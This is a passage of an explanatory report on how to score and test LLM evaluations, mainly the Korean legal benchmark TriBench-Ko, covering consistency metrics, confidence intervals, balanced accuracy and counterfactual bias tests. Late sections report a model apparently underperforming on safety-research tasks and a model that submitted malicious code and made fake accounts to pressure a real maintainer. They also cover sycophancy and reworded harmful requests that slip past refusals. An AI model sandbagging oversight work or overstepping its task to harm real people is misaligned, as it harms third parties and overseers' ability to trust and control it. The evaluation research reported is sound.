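Rabanser and colleagues, who also propose a separate consistency metric for agents, give another reason not to rely on the average alone. An agent that always fails on the same known tasks can be useful, because people can take over those tasks. They can't do this if an agent fails equally often but unpredictably. Of two models that are both right 80% of the time, one that always fails on the same targets has a strict score of 0.80 over five tries, while one with an 80% chance of being right on every target scores 0.33. The argument only works if someone knows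 where the first model fails, and on a new court decision with no answer key, a stable error looks the same as a stable correct answer.

One argument for the mean score is that it estimates the risk in ordinary use. If the test resembles a clerk's work, the chance that the clerk gets a wrong answer when asking a question once is one minus the mean score. The strict score would exaggerate that chance. It also discards information by treating a target with four right answers out of five the same as one with none.

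The strict score also depends on how many variants the evaluator writes. Adding a variant can lower the score but never raise it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models kept producing new answers as the number of paraphrases rose to five. A strict score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of variants.

Averages can hide a lot of instability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' answers to original questions with their most common answers across paraphrases. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on one factual benchmark both ways, but its result differed on 23% of the questions. Some changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, while others were gains and losses in correct answers that canceled out. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 1.2 percentage points, but its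 result differed on 9% of the questions.

The best solution is to publish the strict and mean scores together with k. With two yes/no answers per target, readers can work out everything else from these. With more than two, the evaluator should also report the share of targets that the model got right at least once. Subtracting the strict score from this share gives the share of unstable targets, meaning those with a mix of right and wrong answers, for any k. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports this difference for three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54.2% and every time on 31.2%, so about 23% were unstable. On another group of 18 tasks, the difference was zero because the model never succeeded.

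When a test uses several wordings, its worst-case score can be either the lowest average for any one wording or the strict score, which takes the worst result for each target separately. Suppose each of two wordings causes errors on a different 10% of targets. Both wordings score 90%, so the choice of wording seems not to matter, but the strict score is 80%. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* proves that the gap between the best and worst wordings for a whole test can't exceed the average gap for individual targets. It also measures variation separately on the examples that a model can solve, because targets the model always gets wrong show no variation and would make it look robust.

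The lowest average over the whole test is the right summary when an institution will use one standard prompt but hasn't chosen it yet. If it can choose, the best wording matters more. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum score for developers who build a fixed prompt into a product, provided that they check the chosen prompt on new examples. They recommend the average for developers presenting a new model. For products where users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

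combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

The penalty can be severe. On a rhyming task, the older model Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged 0.17 across prompts, which gives a combined score of about 0.32.

The worst result for each target is the better score to use when a single failure would be serious and the institution can't control the wording. Bad prompts are hard to avoid in advance, because *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the worst wording was almost impossible to predict without knowing which model would receive it. This score is even more suitable for safety tests, because an attacker can keep rewording a harmful request until one version works.

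## Testing each item once

Under the single protocol, each target has only one judgment, so the strict and mean scores are equal. *TriBench-Ko* uses this protocol for four of its eight risks, which have 665 targets in total. In one sample prompt, a buyer has paid for goods that the seller never delivered, and nothing in the facts shows that anyone validly canceled the contract. The model has to decide whether it is appropriate to say that the seller is probably in default. The evaluator then compares the model's one-word reply with the label.

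One answer per target is enough when the test has many items with fixed correct answers and the evaluator only wants an average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in such an average into two parts. The evaluator could have drawn easier or harder questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently. For n independent questions:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

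Adding questions reduces both sources of variance in the measured accuracy, but repeating the same questions reduces only the variance within each question. Suppose the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance within a question is 1/6 on average. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance of the estimate by a third, while asking twice as many questions cuts it by half. But new questions may cost far more than extra calls to the model, especially if attorneys have to check them.

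A single test doesn't show whether a particular answer would survive a rerun. It can't distinguish a model that always fails on the same targets from one that fails equally often but at random. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because an evaluator with only one can't separate random noise from real differences in how a system handles particular items. An evaluator who had used only one prompt would also have missed that gpt-4o changes its answer on 18.6% of targets when the wording changes.

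### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

A single score can estimate two quantities, which NIST calls *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the test could have included. A developer checking whether an update has made a model worse on a standard test needs benchmark accuracy, while a court choosing a tool needs generalized accuracy because its staff will ask about cases that aren't in the test.

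The average score can serve as the estimate for both, but the confidence intervals differ. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is how the model happened to answer. For generalized accuracy, there is also uncertainty about which questions the evaluator happened to pick. With 600 questions and Miller's even spread of difficulty, the 95% intervals would be:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
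|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| 5 | ±1.5 points | ±2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.3 points |

With unlimited answers, the evaluator would know exactly how well the model does on these 600 questions but would still be unsure about others.

An evaluator can't calculate the ±3.3 by testing each question once, because it depends on how much the answers to each question vary. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, which gives ±4.0. According to NIST's *New Report*, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

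Even the interval for generalized accuracy is too narrow if the questions come in groups. Miller found that allowing for the groups made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *TriBench-Ko* has five omission statements per source text, and gpt-5.4 judged 57.8% of the 180 statements correctly. The interval is about ±7 points if the statements are independent, but ±16 if the model gets the five statements about each text either all right or all wrong. The true margin is probably between the two.

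*TriBench-Ko* took its cases from a reference collection for the bar examination, so its intervals apply to cases like these, not to the routine disputes that fill a court's schedule. The intervals also don't cover other wordings of the prompt. Messing treats both items and prompt wordings as random draws in order to generalize to new ones, but a test with only one wording can't be used to estimate how much wording matters.

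Small tests need different methods. Suppose a model gets all 25 statements right in one of the smaller *TriBench-Ko* categories. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also gives zero because every sample contains only correct answers. Yet a model with an 11% failure rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and warned against bootstrap intervals at that size. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

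### What a mixed model adds

NIST recommends considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is as well as how good each language model is. In its simplest form, it assumes that the probability p of a correct answer follows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

The method treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates everything together. If most language models fail a question, its estimated difficulty goes up.

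NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions hold, the method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging does. NIST also used it to separate the variation between questions from the variation within them on the table and logic tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were especially hard for these models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the method's difficulty estimates. An evaluator can use such estimates to find questions to recheck, since a question that nearly every strong model fails may have a wrong answer key.

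The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, though the method offers some ways to check them. The method also can't help when only one language model has answered each question once, because a wrong answer could equally be due to a hard question or bad luck. The evaluator needs several models or several answers per question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used repeated runs and gave each prompt its own term in the statistical model, so that several answers to one prompt would not count as independent evidence.

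### Baselines and the habit of saying yes

A precise score can still be misleading if a model could do almost as well by always giving the more common answer. *TriBench-Ko* reports the accuracy of doing so, called the *majority baseline*, for the hardest and easiest combinations of task and risk, six of which use the single protocol:

| Task and risk | Average accuracy of 13 models | Majority baseline | Difference in points |
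|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent retrieval, omission | 33.2% | 76.0% | −42.8 |
| Summarization, statutory misapplication | 59.4% | 52.0% | +7.4 |
| Summarization, omission | 60.0% | 58.2% | +1.8 |
| Summarization, adjudicative overreach | 77.4% | 60.0% | +17.4 |
| Evidence analysis, hallucination | 80.6% | 60.0% | +20.6 |
| Summarization, hallucination | 86.3% | 58.2% | +28.1 |

The models seem about equally good at spotting misapplied statutes and omissions in summaries, but on omissions they barely beat the baseline.

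On omission in precedent retrieval, the models averaged 33.2%, worse than a coin flip. The correct answer is almost certainly no more often than yes, since otherwise the models that nearly always say yes would have pulled the average much higher. If so, always saying yes would score 24%, which is closer to the models' average than a coin flip is. Much of this failure could therefore come from models answering yes to almost everything.

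*Balanced accuracy* makes such a habit easier to detect. It is the average of two shares: the true yes targets that the model accepts and the true no targets that it rejects. A model that always says yes gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 0.5 however many targets have the answer yes. The figures below cover all eight risks:

| Model | Share of yes answers | Yes targets accepted | No targets rejected | Balanced accuracy |
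|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 50.7% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 0.867 |
| gpt-4o | 60.7% | 84.5% | 64.7% | 0.746 |
| kt-midm-2.0 | 43.5% | 66.8% | 81.4% | 0.741 |
| gemma-3-12b | 70.9% | 85.1% | 44.3% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 98.2% | 4.7% | 0.514 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.500 |

gemma-3-12b accepts correct statements almost as reliably as gpt-5.4. Only the incorrect statements reveal how much worse it is.

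In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend this measure for choosing judge models because, unlike accuracy and macro-F1, it doesn't depend on the mix of labels. Suppose a model accepts 85% of yes targets and rejects 65% of no targets. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75 with any mix, but its macro-F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.67 when the share of yes targets drops from half to 24%. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of the responses broke a safety rule. One judge model caught 76% of these violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy and macro-F1 but lower balanced accuracy.

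Balanced accuracy doesn't show how often a user will get a wrong answer. gpt-4o and kt-midm-2.0 have nearly the same balanced accuracy. But if 90% of the statements in a court's work were correct, and the models performed as they did on the benchmark, gpt-4o would be right about 83% of the time and kt-midm-2.0 about 68%. gpt-4o would also accept 35% of the incorrect statements, but kt-midm-2.0 only 19%, so which model is safer depends on whether someone checks the statements it accepts.

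A model can have low balanced accuracy on omission targets because it has trouble noticing missing content or because it has a general habit of saying yes. To distinguish these causes, *TriBench-Ko* also considers each model's overall share of yes answers. gpt-5.4 scores only 0.581 on the omission targets but rejects 87.2% of all targets whose correct answer is no, so it seems to have a specific problem with missing content. A.X-3.1-Light scores 0.500, but there is no way to tell whether it has the same problem, because its habit of saying yes would lead it to accept an incomplete summary even if it could recognize the gap.

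The wording of the question is another possible explanation. The sample summarization prompts ask whether a summary is accurate, not whether it is complete. If the omission items use the same wording, a model might accept an incomplete summary because everything in it is true.

Models don't always lean toward yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal texts, comparing neutral questions, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void", with yes/no versions. In English, the yes/no versions produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to no. German and Polish showed no clear pattern across models. Llama-3.1-8B said yes to only 34 of 755 German questions (4.5%), but to 96.8% of the targets in *TriBench-Ko*. The tasks and settings differed as well as the language, so evaluators need to measure the lean toward yes or no on their own test.

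### Scoring the probabilities of yes and no

An evaluator can sometimes get more information from a single call by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. Miller proposes using the probability of the correct answer as the score for each question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for yes/no questions that allows for several ways of writing each answer:

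p(yes) = total probability of yes tokens / (total probability of yes tokens + total probability of no tokens)

Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to tokens that mean yes, 20% to tokens that mean no and the rest to other words. Then p(yes) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The model scores 0.75 if the right answer is yes and 0.25 if it is no. This is the expected score from sampling yes/no answers at temperature 1, so using it removes the variance within questions. In Miller's example, where that variance is two-thirds of the total, one call per question gives the same precision as sampling each question an unlimited number of times.

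Setting the temperature to zero doesn't have the same benefit, because it rounds each chance of a correct answer up to 1 or down to 0. In the same example, this increases the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the gain from removing randomness. It can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer range evenly from one-third to 1, the average is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting.

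Token probabilities also give some idea of whether an answer would stay the same on a rerun, since a change is more likely when p(yes) is close to 0.5. They don't show whether the answer would change with different wording, and a high p(yes) doesn't mean that yes is probably right.

For some models, the probability-based score is practically the same as the plain yes or no. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that the losing answer had a median probability of about one in ten billion across 153 verdicts from Gemma and Qwen models.

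The method also requires the model to answer immediately. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked small judge models which of two responses was better. Three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the labels for the two responses. When the evaluator compared only the probabilities of the two verdict tokens on these pairs, the result nearly always favored whichever response came first. Swapping the order reversed the result on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the models could write out their answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten setups, so comparing only the verdict tokens distorted measured consistency much more than average accuracy. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model starts with a verdict, which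 takes one quick check per pair and no answer key.

Miller limits the method to tests without written reasoning. If a model reasons first, the probability of its final yes or no depends on the reasoning it happened to write, and another attempt could reach the opposite conclusion. The evaluator then has to sample several complete answers instead.

Many leading models don't provide token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message for GPT-5-series models saying that reasoning models don't support them, but the user could still get some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, states that the interface ignores requests for these probabilities. The interface also rejects temperatures below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, so an evaluator couldn't use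 it to run *TriBench-Ko* on those models at the original temperature of zero.

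## Changing the input and keeping the question

A model that answers a question correctly may have relied on a detail that should not matter. An evaluator can test for this by changing the detail and asking the same question again. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*, because the second describes the case as it would be if one fact were different.

### Building a pair

The procedure has five steps:

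1. Choose a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the plaintiff's sex in the mortgage decision.
2. Change that detail wherever it appears, and change nothing else.
3. Check that every candidate statement still has the same correct label.
4. Put both versions to the model in separate conversations, with the same question and settings.
5. Compare the two answers to each target, not just the two averages.

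It is hard to change one detail of an input and nothing else. If the evaluator changes the plaintiff from a man to a woman but leaves a "his" further down, the court decision contradicts itself, and the contradiction may affect the model's answer. In their study of Chinese sentencing, Hu and colleagues first identified the sentence that reveals each detail and searched the whole document for exact matches. If they found none, they used a language model to look for the passage and had experts review the result. They also sent each version as a separate query so that the model couldn't compare them.

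Checking the labels takes legal knowledge. The plaintiff's sex is irrelevant to the mortgage decision but could be central to a dispute about pregnancy discrimination. Changing someone's nationality could raise the question of which country's law applies.

The printed example in *TriBench-Ko* changes both the source text and the candidate statement, although according to the explanation below it, the question and the statement stay fixed. The first version of the statement mentions "the plaintiff", and the second mentions the plaintiff "who is a woman". If the model's answer flips, the cause could be the new source text or the new statement. The evaluator could have avoided this by keeping the first statement, which is true of both versions of the source text.

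The first statement also doesn't give the plaintiff's sex, so on sex the pair compares a woman with an unspecified person rather than with a man. A model might flip its answer in response to any added detail. Adding a version in which the plaintiff "is a man" would help separate a reaction to women from a reaction to any mention of sex.

### Changes that should move the answer

A model that ignores the source text never changes its answer when the text changes. Checking against an answer key identifies a model that always says yes, like A.X-3.1-Light, but even correct answers don't prove that a model used the text. The mortgage decision has been public for years, so a model might judge the summaries from what it learned about the decision in training.

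The evaluator therefore also needs directional pairs, in which the changed fact should change the answer. For example, they could rewrite the decision so that the Supreme Court accepts the lower court's reasoning. A summary stating that the Court rejected this reasoning would then go from correct to incorrect, but a model answering from memory would still label the summary correct.

Four imaginary models show why a test needs both kinds of pair:

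| Model's behavior | Answer stays the same when it should | Answer changes correctly when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Starts with the right answer and reverses it after any edit | 0% | 100% |
| Uses only the relevant facts | 100% | 100% |

The coin-tosser gets 25% in the last column because it has to be right on both versions.

*TriBench-Ko* includes correct and incorrect statements about the same text, so a model can't do well without using the statement. But all of its input variants are supposed to leave the answer unchanged, so they don't test whether a model changes its answer when it should. Directional pairs test this, but they take more work to write because a lawyer has to determine the new label for each statement and make the rest of the decision consistent with the new fact.

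### Flips and bias

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 contract disputes in two versions, one with a male plaintiff and one with a female plaintiff. In each dispute the plaintiff wants the contract declared void, and the model has to say whether the contract is void. One model gives different answers in 15 pairs. In 12 of them only the man wins, and in the other three only the woman wins. A second model also gives different answers in 15 pairs, but eight favor the man and seven favor the woman.

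Both models have a flip rate of 7.5%, so they are equally unstable. Only the first shows good evidence of *bias*, meaning a net shift against one group.

The *McNemar test* checks whether the flips lean one way more than chance would explain. It ignores the 185 pairs with matching answers because they carry no information about direction. If the model has no bias, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 12 of 15 flips go against women is:

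(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2<sup>15</sup> = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.018

The first bracket adds up the numbers of ways to choose 12, 13, 14 and 15 flips out of 15. Doubling the result to allow for a bias in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. For the second model, the p-value is 1, because 15 flips can't split more evenly than eight and seven.

With many flips, the evaluator can use a simpler formula, where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction:

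McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The formula gives 5.4 for the first model and 0.07 for the second, but the exact calculation is safer with only 15 flips.

The evaluator should also report the size of the shift. The first model favors men by (12 − 3)/200, or 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 8.2. The second favors them by 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 4.3. The second result is weak evidence that the model is fair, since its interval includes a bias almost as large as the first model's estimated bias.

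Comparing only the averages would hide the first model's bias. Suppose it rules for 160 of the men and 151 of the women, a difference of 4.5 points. If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated groups of 200, the margin of error on that difference is about ±8 points, more than twice as wide as with pairs. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences in how hard the disputes are to win, which affect both versions equally.

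The McNemar test assumes the pairs are independent, so the evidence would be much weaker if all 12 flips against women came from statements about the same three decisions.

An evaluator can describe a flip as going against a group only if one answer is worse for that group. In the contract example, "no" means the plaintiff loses. In *TriBench-Ko*, the model judges whether a summary is accurate, and neither answer directly helps or hurts the plaintiff. A one-sided shift toward wrong answers would mean the model is less reliable on cases about women. That could still harm them, but the model wouldn't be ruling against them.

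### The demographic results in TriBench-Ko

*TriBench-Ko* breaks down its demographic-bias results by attribute for four models:

| Changed attribute | gpt-5.4 | gpt-5.4-mini | Qwen3.5-9B | kt-midm-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Nationality | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.700 |

The paper concludes that gender is the hardest attribute for these models. It doesn't give the number of rows behind each score, but every gender score is a multiple of 0.05 and every other score is a multiple of 0.1. The simplest explanation is that gender has 20 rows and each other attribute has 10. At five statements per item, this would mean four source items for gender and two for each of the others.

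If so, gpt-5.4 got 13 of 20 gender rows right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. It got all 10 socioeconomic rows right, with an interval of 72% to 100%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference. This p-value treats statements about the same decision as independent, so the real evidence for a difference is weaker.

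The scores also measure correctness instead of flips. gpt-5.4 may have failed seven gender statements because the plaintiff became a woman, or it may have failed the same seven in the original decision. The statements may just be hard, because kt-midm-2.0, a much weaker model overall, has the same gender score as gpt-5.4, as does Qwen3.5-9B. A bias common to all three models could also explain the equal scores.

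The same issue affects the main ranking. *TriBench-Ko* defines demographic bias as a change in the model's judgment when a protected attribute changes. A.X-3.1-Light never changes its answer, so it has no demographic bias by this definition. Yet its macro-F1 on this risk, 0.357, is the lowest of all 13 models because so many of its answers are wrong.

The flip rates calculated from the strict and mean scores are more informative. gpt-5.4's rate of 8.8% under the input-variant protocol is about 15 flips. Among the six models with published scores, the rate ranges from 5.8% for Qwen3.5-9B to 10.4% for gpt-4o. But the paper doesn't report how many flips went from correct to wrong and how many went from wrong to correct. gpt-5.4's 15 flips could have split 12 to 3 or 8 to 7, and only the first would be good evidence of a net shift.

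### A larger test of judicial bias

Hu and colleagues separate instability from bias using JudiFair, their dataset of Chinese criminal cases. They asked 16 models to predict the prison sentences, an outcome with a clear direction because a longer sentence is worse for the defendant.

They calculated three measures:

- **Inconsistency** is the share of documents for which the model's output changes when the detail changes. It counts changes in either direction.
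- **Bias** is a systematic shift toward longer or shorter sentences for one value of a detail, such as female defendants.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** is a difference in how far the model's predictions are from the real sentences. If a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women when the real sentence is 150 for both, it is biased but equally inaccurate for each group.

To measure bias, Hu and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each document its own baseline. A document about a serious crime has a high baseline in all its versions, so the regression measures only the differences between versions of the same document. This extends paired comparison to an outcome measured in months. They also accounted for the correlation between results from the same document.

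The study tested 96 values of the 65 details on each model, so even an unbiased model would show about five significant effects at the 5% level by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely each model's number of significant effects would be if they were all due to chance. A model needs at least 10 for the total to be significant at the 5% level. The calculation treats the 96 tests as independent, which is doubtful if they use many of the same documents.

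At temperature zero, 14 of 15 models showed significant bias overall, and 14 of 15 showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy. The paper gives average inconsistency as over 15% in one sentence and around 18% in the next. Some of this inconsistency would probably have occurred without any change to the facts. Demographic details produced more significant biases than other details. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 models, while the victim's age had a significant effect in only one.

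The direction of the shifts often matched earlier research on human judges. Where the effects were significant, models were generally more lenient to women and tended to give longer sentences to people with rural household registration. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn such patterns from real judgments. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also reacted to details that Chinese court documents rarely mention, such as sexual orientation.

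More inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, and raising the temperature increased inconsistency while reducing the number of significant biases. The paper raises the possibility in its conclusion that randomness reduces bias, but its analysis also includes a simpler explanation, that noisier answers make a real shift of the same size harder to detect. This could also help explain why more accurate models seemed more biased, if their answers were less noisy.

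The main results give the number of statistically significant effects but not their sizes. With about 1,100 documents per detail, even a small average difference could be significant. The models' predicted sentences were off by about 65 months on average, so none of the models was close to being usable for this task. Most were small or medium-sized and lacked extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to current models.

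### Adding details instead of replacing one

An evaluator can also keep the original facts and add irrelevant ones. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether such additions change a model's estimate of a psychiatric patient's risk of hospitalization. They created 50 synthetic patients with 15 baseline features each, such as diagnosis, depression score and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 irrelevant details in steps of five, such as eye color, pet preference and whether the patient likes chocolate.

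This produced 11 versions of each patient. The researchers ran every version with four prompts and four models, five times each, for a total of 44,000 runs. They averaged the five scores and measured how far each average was from the same patient's baseline, ignoring whether it had gone up or down.

Under all four prompts, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from the baseline as details accumulated. Llama 3.3 70B's did so under three prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6's under two. The abstract reports a significant effect across all models and prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed none under most prompts. One of the two Claude results had a p-value of 0.012, which misses the stricter threshold of about 0.004 that the researchers set because they were testing many hypotheses.

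Panda and colleagues' measure captures instability but can't show bias. If one patient's score rises from 40 to 50 and another's falls from 40 to 30, the average absolute change is 10 but the net shift is zero. Random variation also makes the absolute difference greater than zero. If that variation were constant, it wouldn't explain why the differences grew as the researchers added details. But they also report in the abstract that the outputs became more variable, which could account for some of the growth.

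Some of the added details may have been relevant. One is whether the patient drinks coffee, which a psychiatrist might reasonably consider when a patient sleeps badly. The 15 baseline features also include race and sexual orientation, so the test can't show whether those affect the score.

Adding details also makes the prompt longer, and length alone could affect the model. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) examined 2,075 cases in which models answered mental-health questions. Longer prompts and prompts from naturalistic sources were the strongest predictors of both hallucinations and omissions. A matched comparison didn't support the idea that these failures depended on the user's demographic profile. To rule out length as an explanation, an evaluator can replace one irrelevant detail with another of about the same length.

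### Changing one fact in an agent's task

Agents need a slightly different comparison because they can take many paths through the same task. The evaluator usually runs each version many times and compares how often the agent does something, such as finishing the task or breaking a rule. A run of one version has no natural partner among the runs of the other, so the McNemar test doesn't apply to individual runs.

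OpenAI used this approach to test whether GPT-6 Astra works less effectively on safety research. It built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in whether they presented the work as safety research or capabilities research, which should not affect how well the model does the job. thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. This is a net shift in one direction, but the test doesn't reveal its cause. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic and suggested that the model might find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly.

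In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation, changing a fact that should have made a difference.

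The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a test in which researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far and let it continue. In other runs, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. A model that stayed within the limits of its task should have attacked less often with the edited summary, but the attack rate did not fall.

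When a directional test produces no change, the model may have missed the new fact or may have failed to act on it. AISI could tell which because it also asked the model directly whether going ahead would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even when, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its reasoning during the task often concluded, without valid grounds, that the targets were simulated.

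In Anthropic's own replays, the timing of an edit may have mattered. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), adding a warning to the model's notes before the attack began reduced the share of runs in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the people were real. The early edit warned that the model's actions could harm real people, while the later one left the model to infer this from evidence, so the difference could come from the content of the edits as well as their timing. Testing both edits at both points would separate the two explanations.

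## Changing the prompt and keeping the case

The prompt-variant protocol changes only the request and covers two tests. One uses a *paraphrase* of the question, and a model that changes its answer shows *prompt sensitivity*. The other uses a *leading prompt*, which contains a suggested answer, and a model that moves toward that answer shows *overcompliance*, also called *sycophancy*.

| Change to the request | Example | What a flip suggests |
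|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is this summary accurate?" becomes "Does this summary describe the decision correctly?" | Prompt sensitivity |
| Leading prompt | The user adds that the lower court seemed more persuasive | Overcompliance, if the answer moves toward the suggestion |
| Incentive | The user promises a reward or threatens a punishment | Sensitivity to tone |
| Different question | "Is this summary accurate?" becomes "Is this summary complete?" | Possibly nothing, because the correct answer may have changed |

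A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) compared several kinds of change on the same models. Paraphrases had small, predictable effects on the Qwen3 and Hermes model families, and moving a problem into a business or academic setting barely affected most models. Misleading context lowered every model's average score. Incentives may be less of a problem for strong models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested each of 20 short factual questions neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threatened punishment, and frontier models stayed highly consistent.

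### The printed pair in TriBench-Ko

The appendix of *TriBench-Ko* prints one pair of prompts for this protocol. Both ask the model to output True if a summary of the mortgage decision is accurate and False if it isn't. The second begins with an extra question, roughly translated as "Isn't the lower court's ruling more persuasive?" According to a note in English, the benchmark treats the two prompts as equivalent for grading, even though the second has a leading frame.

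The two prompts are equivalent in that they have the same correct label, since which court argued better has no bearing on whether the summary is accurate. But the second prompt isn't a paraphrase of the first, so the example measures the effect of pressure as well as wording. If the model's answer changes, the suggestion may be the cause, or any change of wording might have had the same effect.

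The paper doesn't state which of its two prompt-variant risks the example illustrates, and its descriptions of them overlap. It defines prompt sensitivity as variation across prompts with the same meaning. But its section on writing the items describes the false statements for this risk as errors that a leading prompt could cause, such as a summary that adopts an incorrect legal conclusion that the user suggested.

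Averaged over the 13 models, strict accuracy was 0.691 for prompt sensitivity and 0.639 for overcompliance. Both tests use two prompts per target, so the number of tries doesn't explain the gap. Leading prompts may well be harder, but the two risks also have different targets and label mixes. In precedent retrieval, for example, the models averaged 59.7% on prompt sensitivity and 48.2% on overcompliance. The majority baselines were 76.0% and 52.0%, so the models fell further below the baseline on prompt sensitivity.

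As with demographic bias, the strict score mixes flips with stable errors. To isolate overcompliance, the evaluator must record which answer the suggestion favors for each target. For example, a hint that the lower court was right might push a model to reject a true summary saying the Supreme Court overruled that court, or to accept a false one saying it agreed. The evaluator can then apply the McNemar test to flips toward and away from the suggestion.

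A third prompt with the opposite hint would make the test stronger by distinguishing overcompliant models, which follow both hints, from unstable ones, whose answers flip in no consistent direction. A fourth prompt could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to check whether extra text alone changes the answer.

### Harmful requests in five forms

Safety benchmarks usually put each harmful request to a model in one standard English wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured what such tests miss. They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and added a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixed English and Chinese version, and an indirect framing of each. Five models each answered all 1,850 prompts at temperature zero, giving 9,250 responses.

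Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the tested models, judged whether each response refused the request and whether it contained practically useful harmful content. The table gives the share of the 370 requests that drew such content:

| Model | Standard form | Worst single form | At least one of the five forms | Safe in the standard form but unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
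| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

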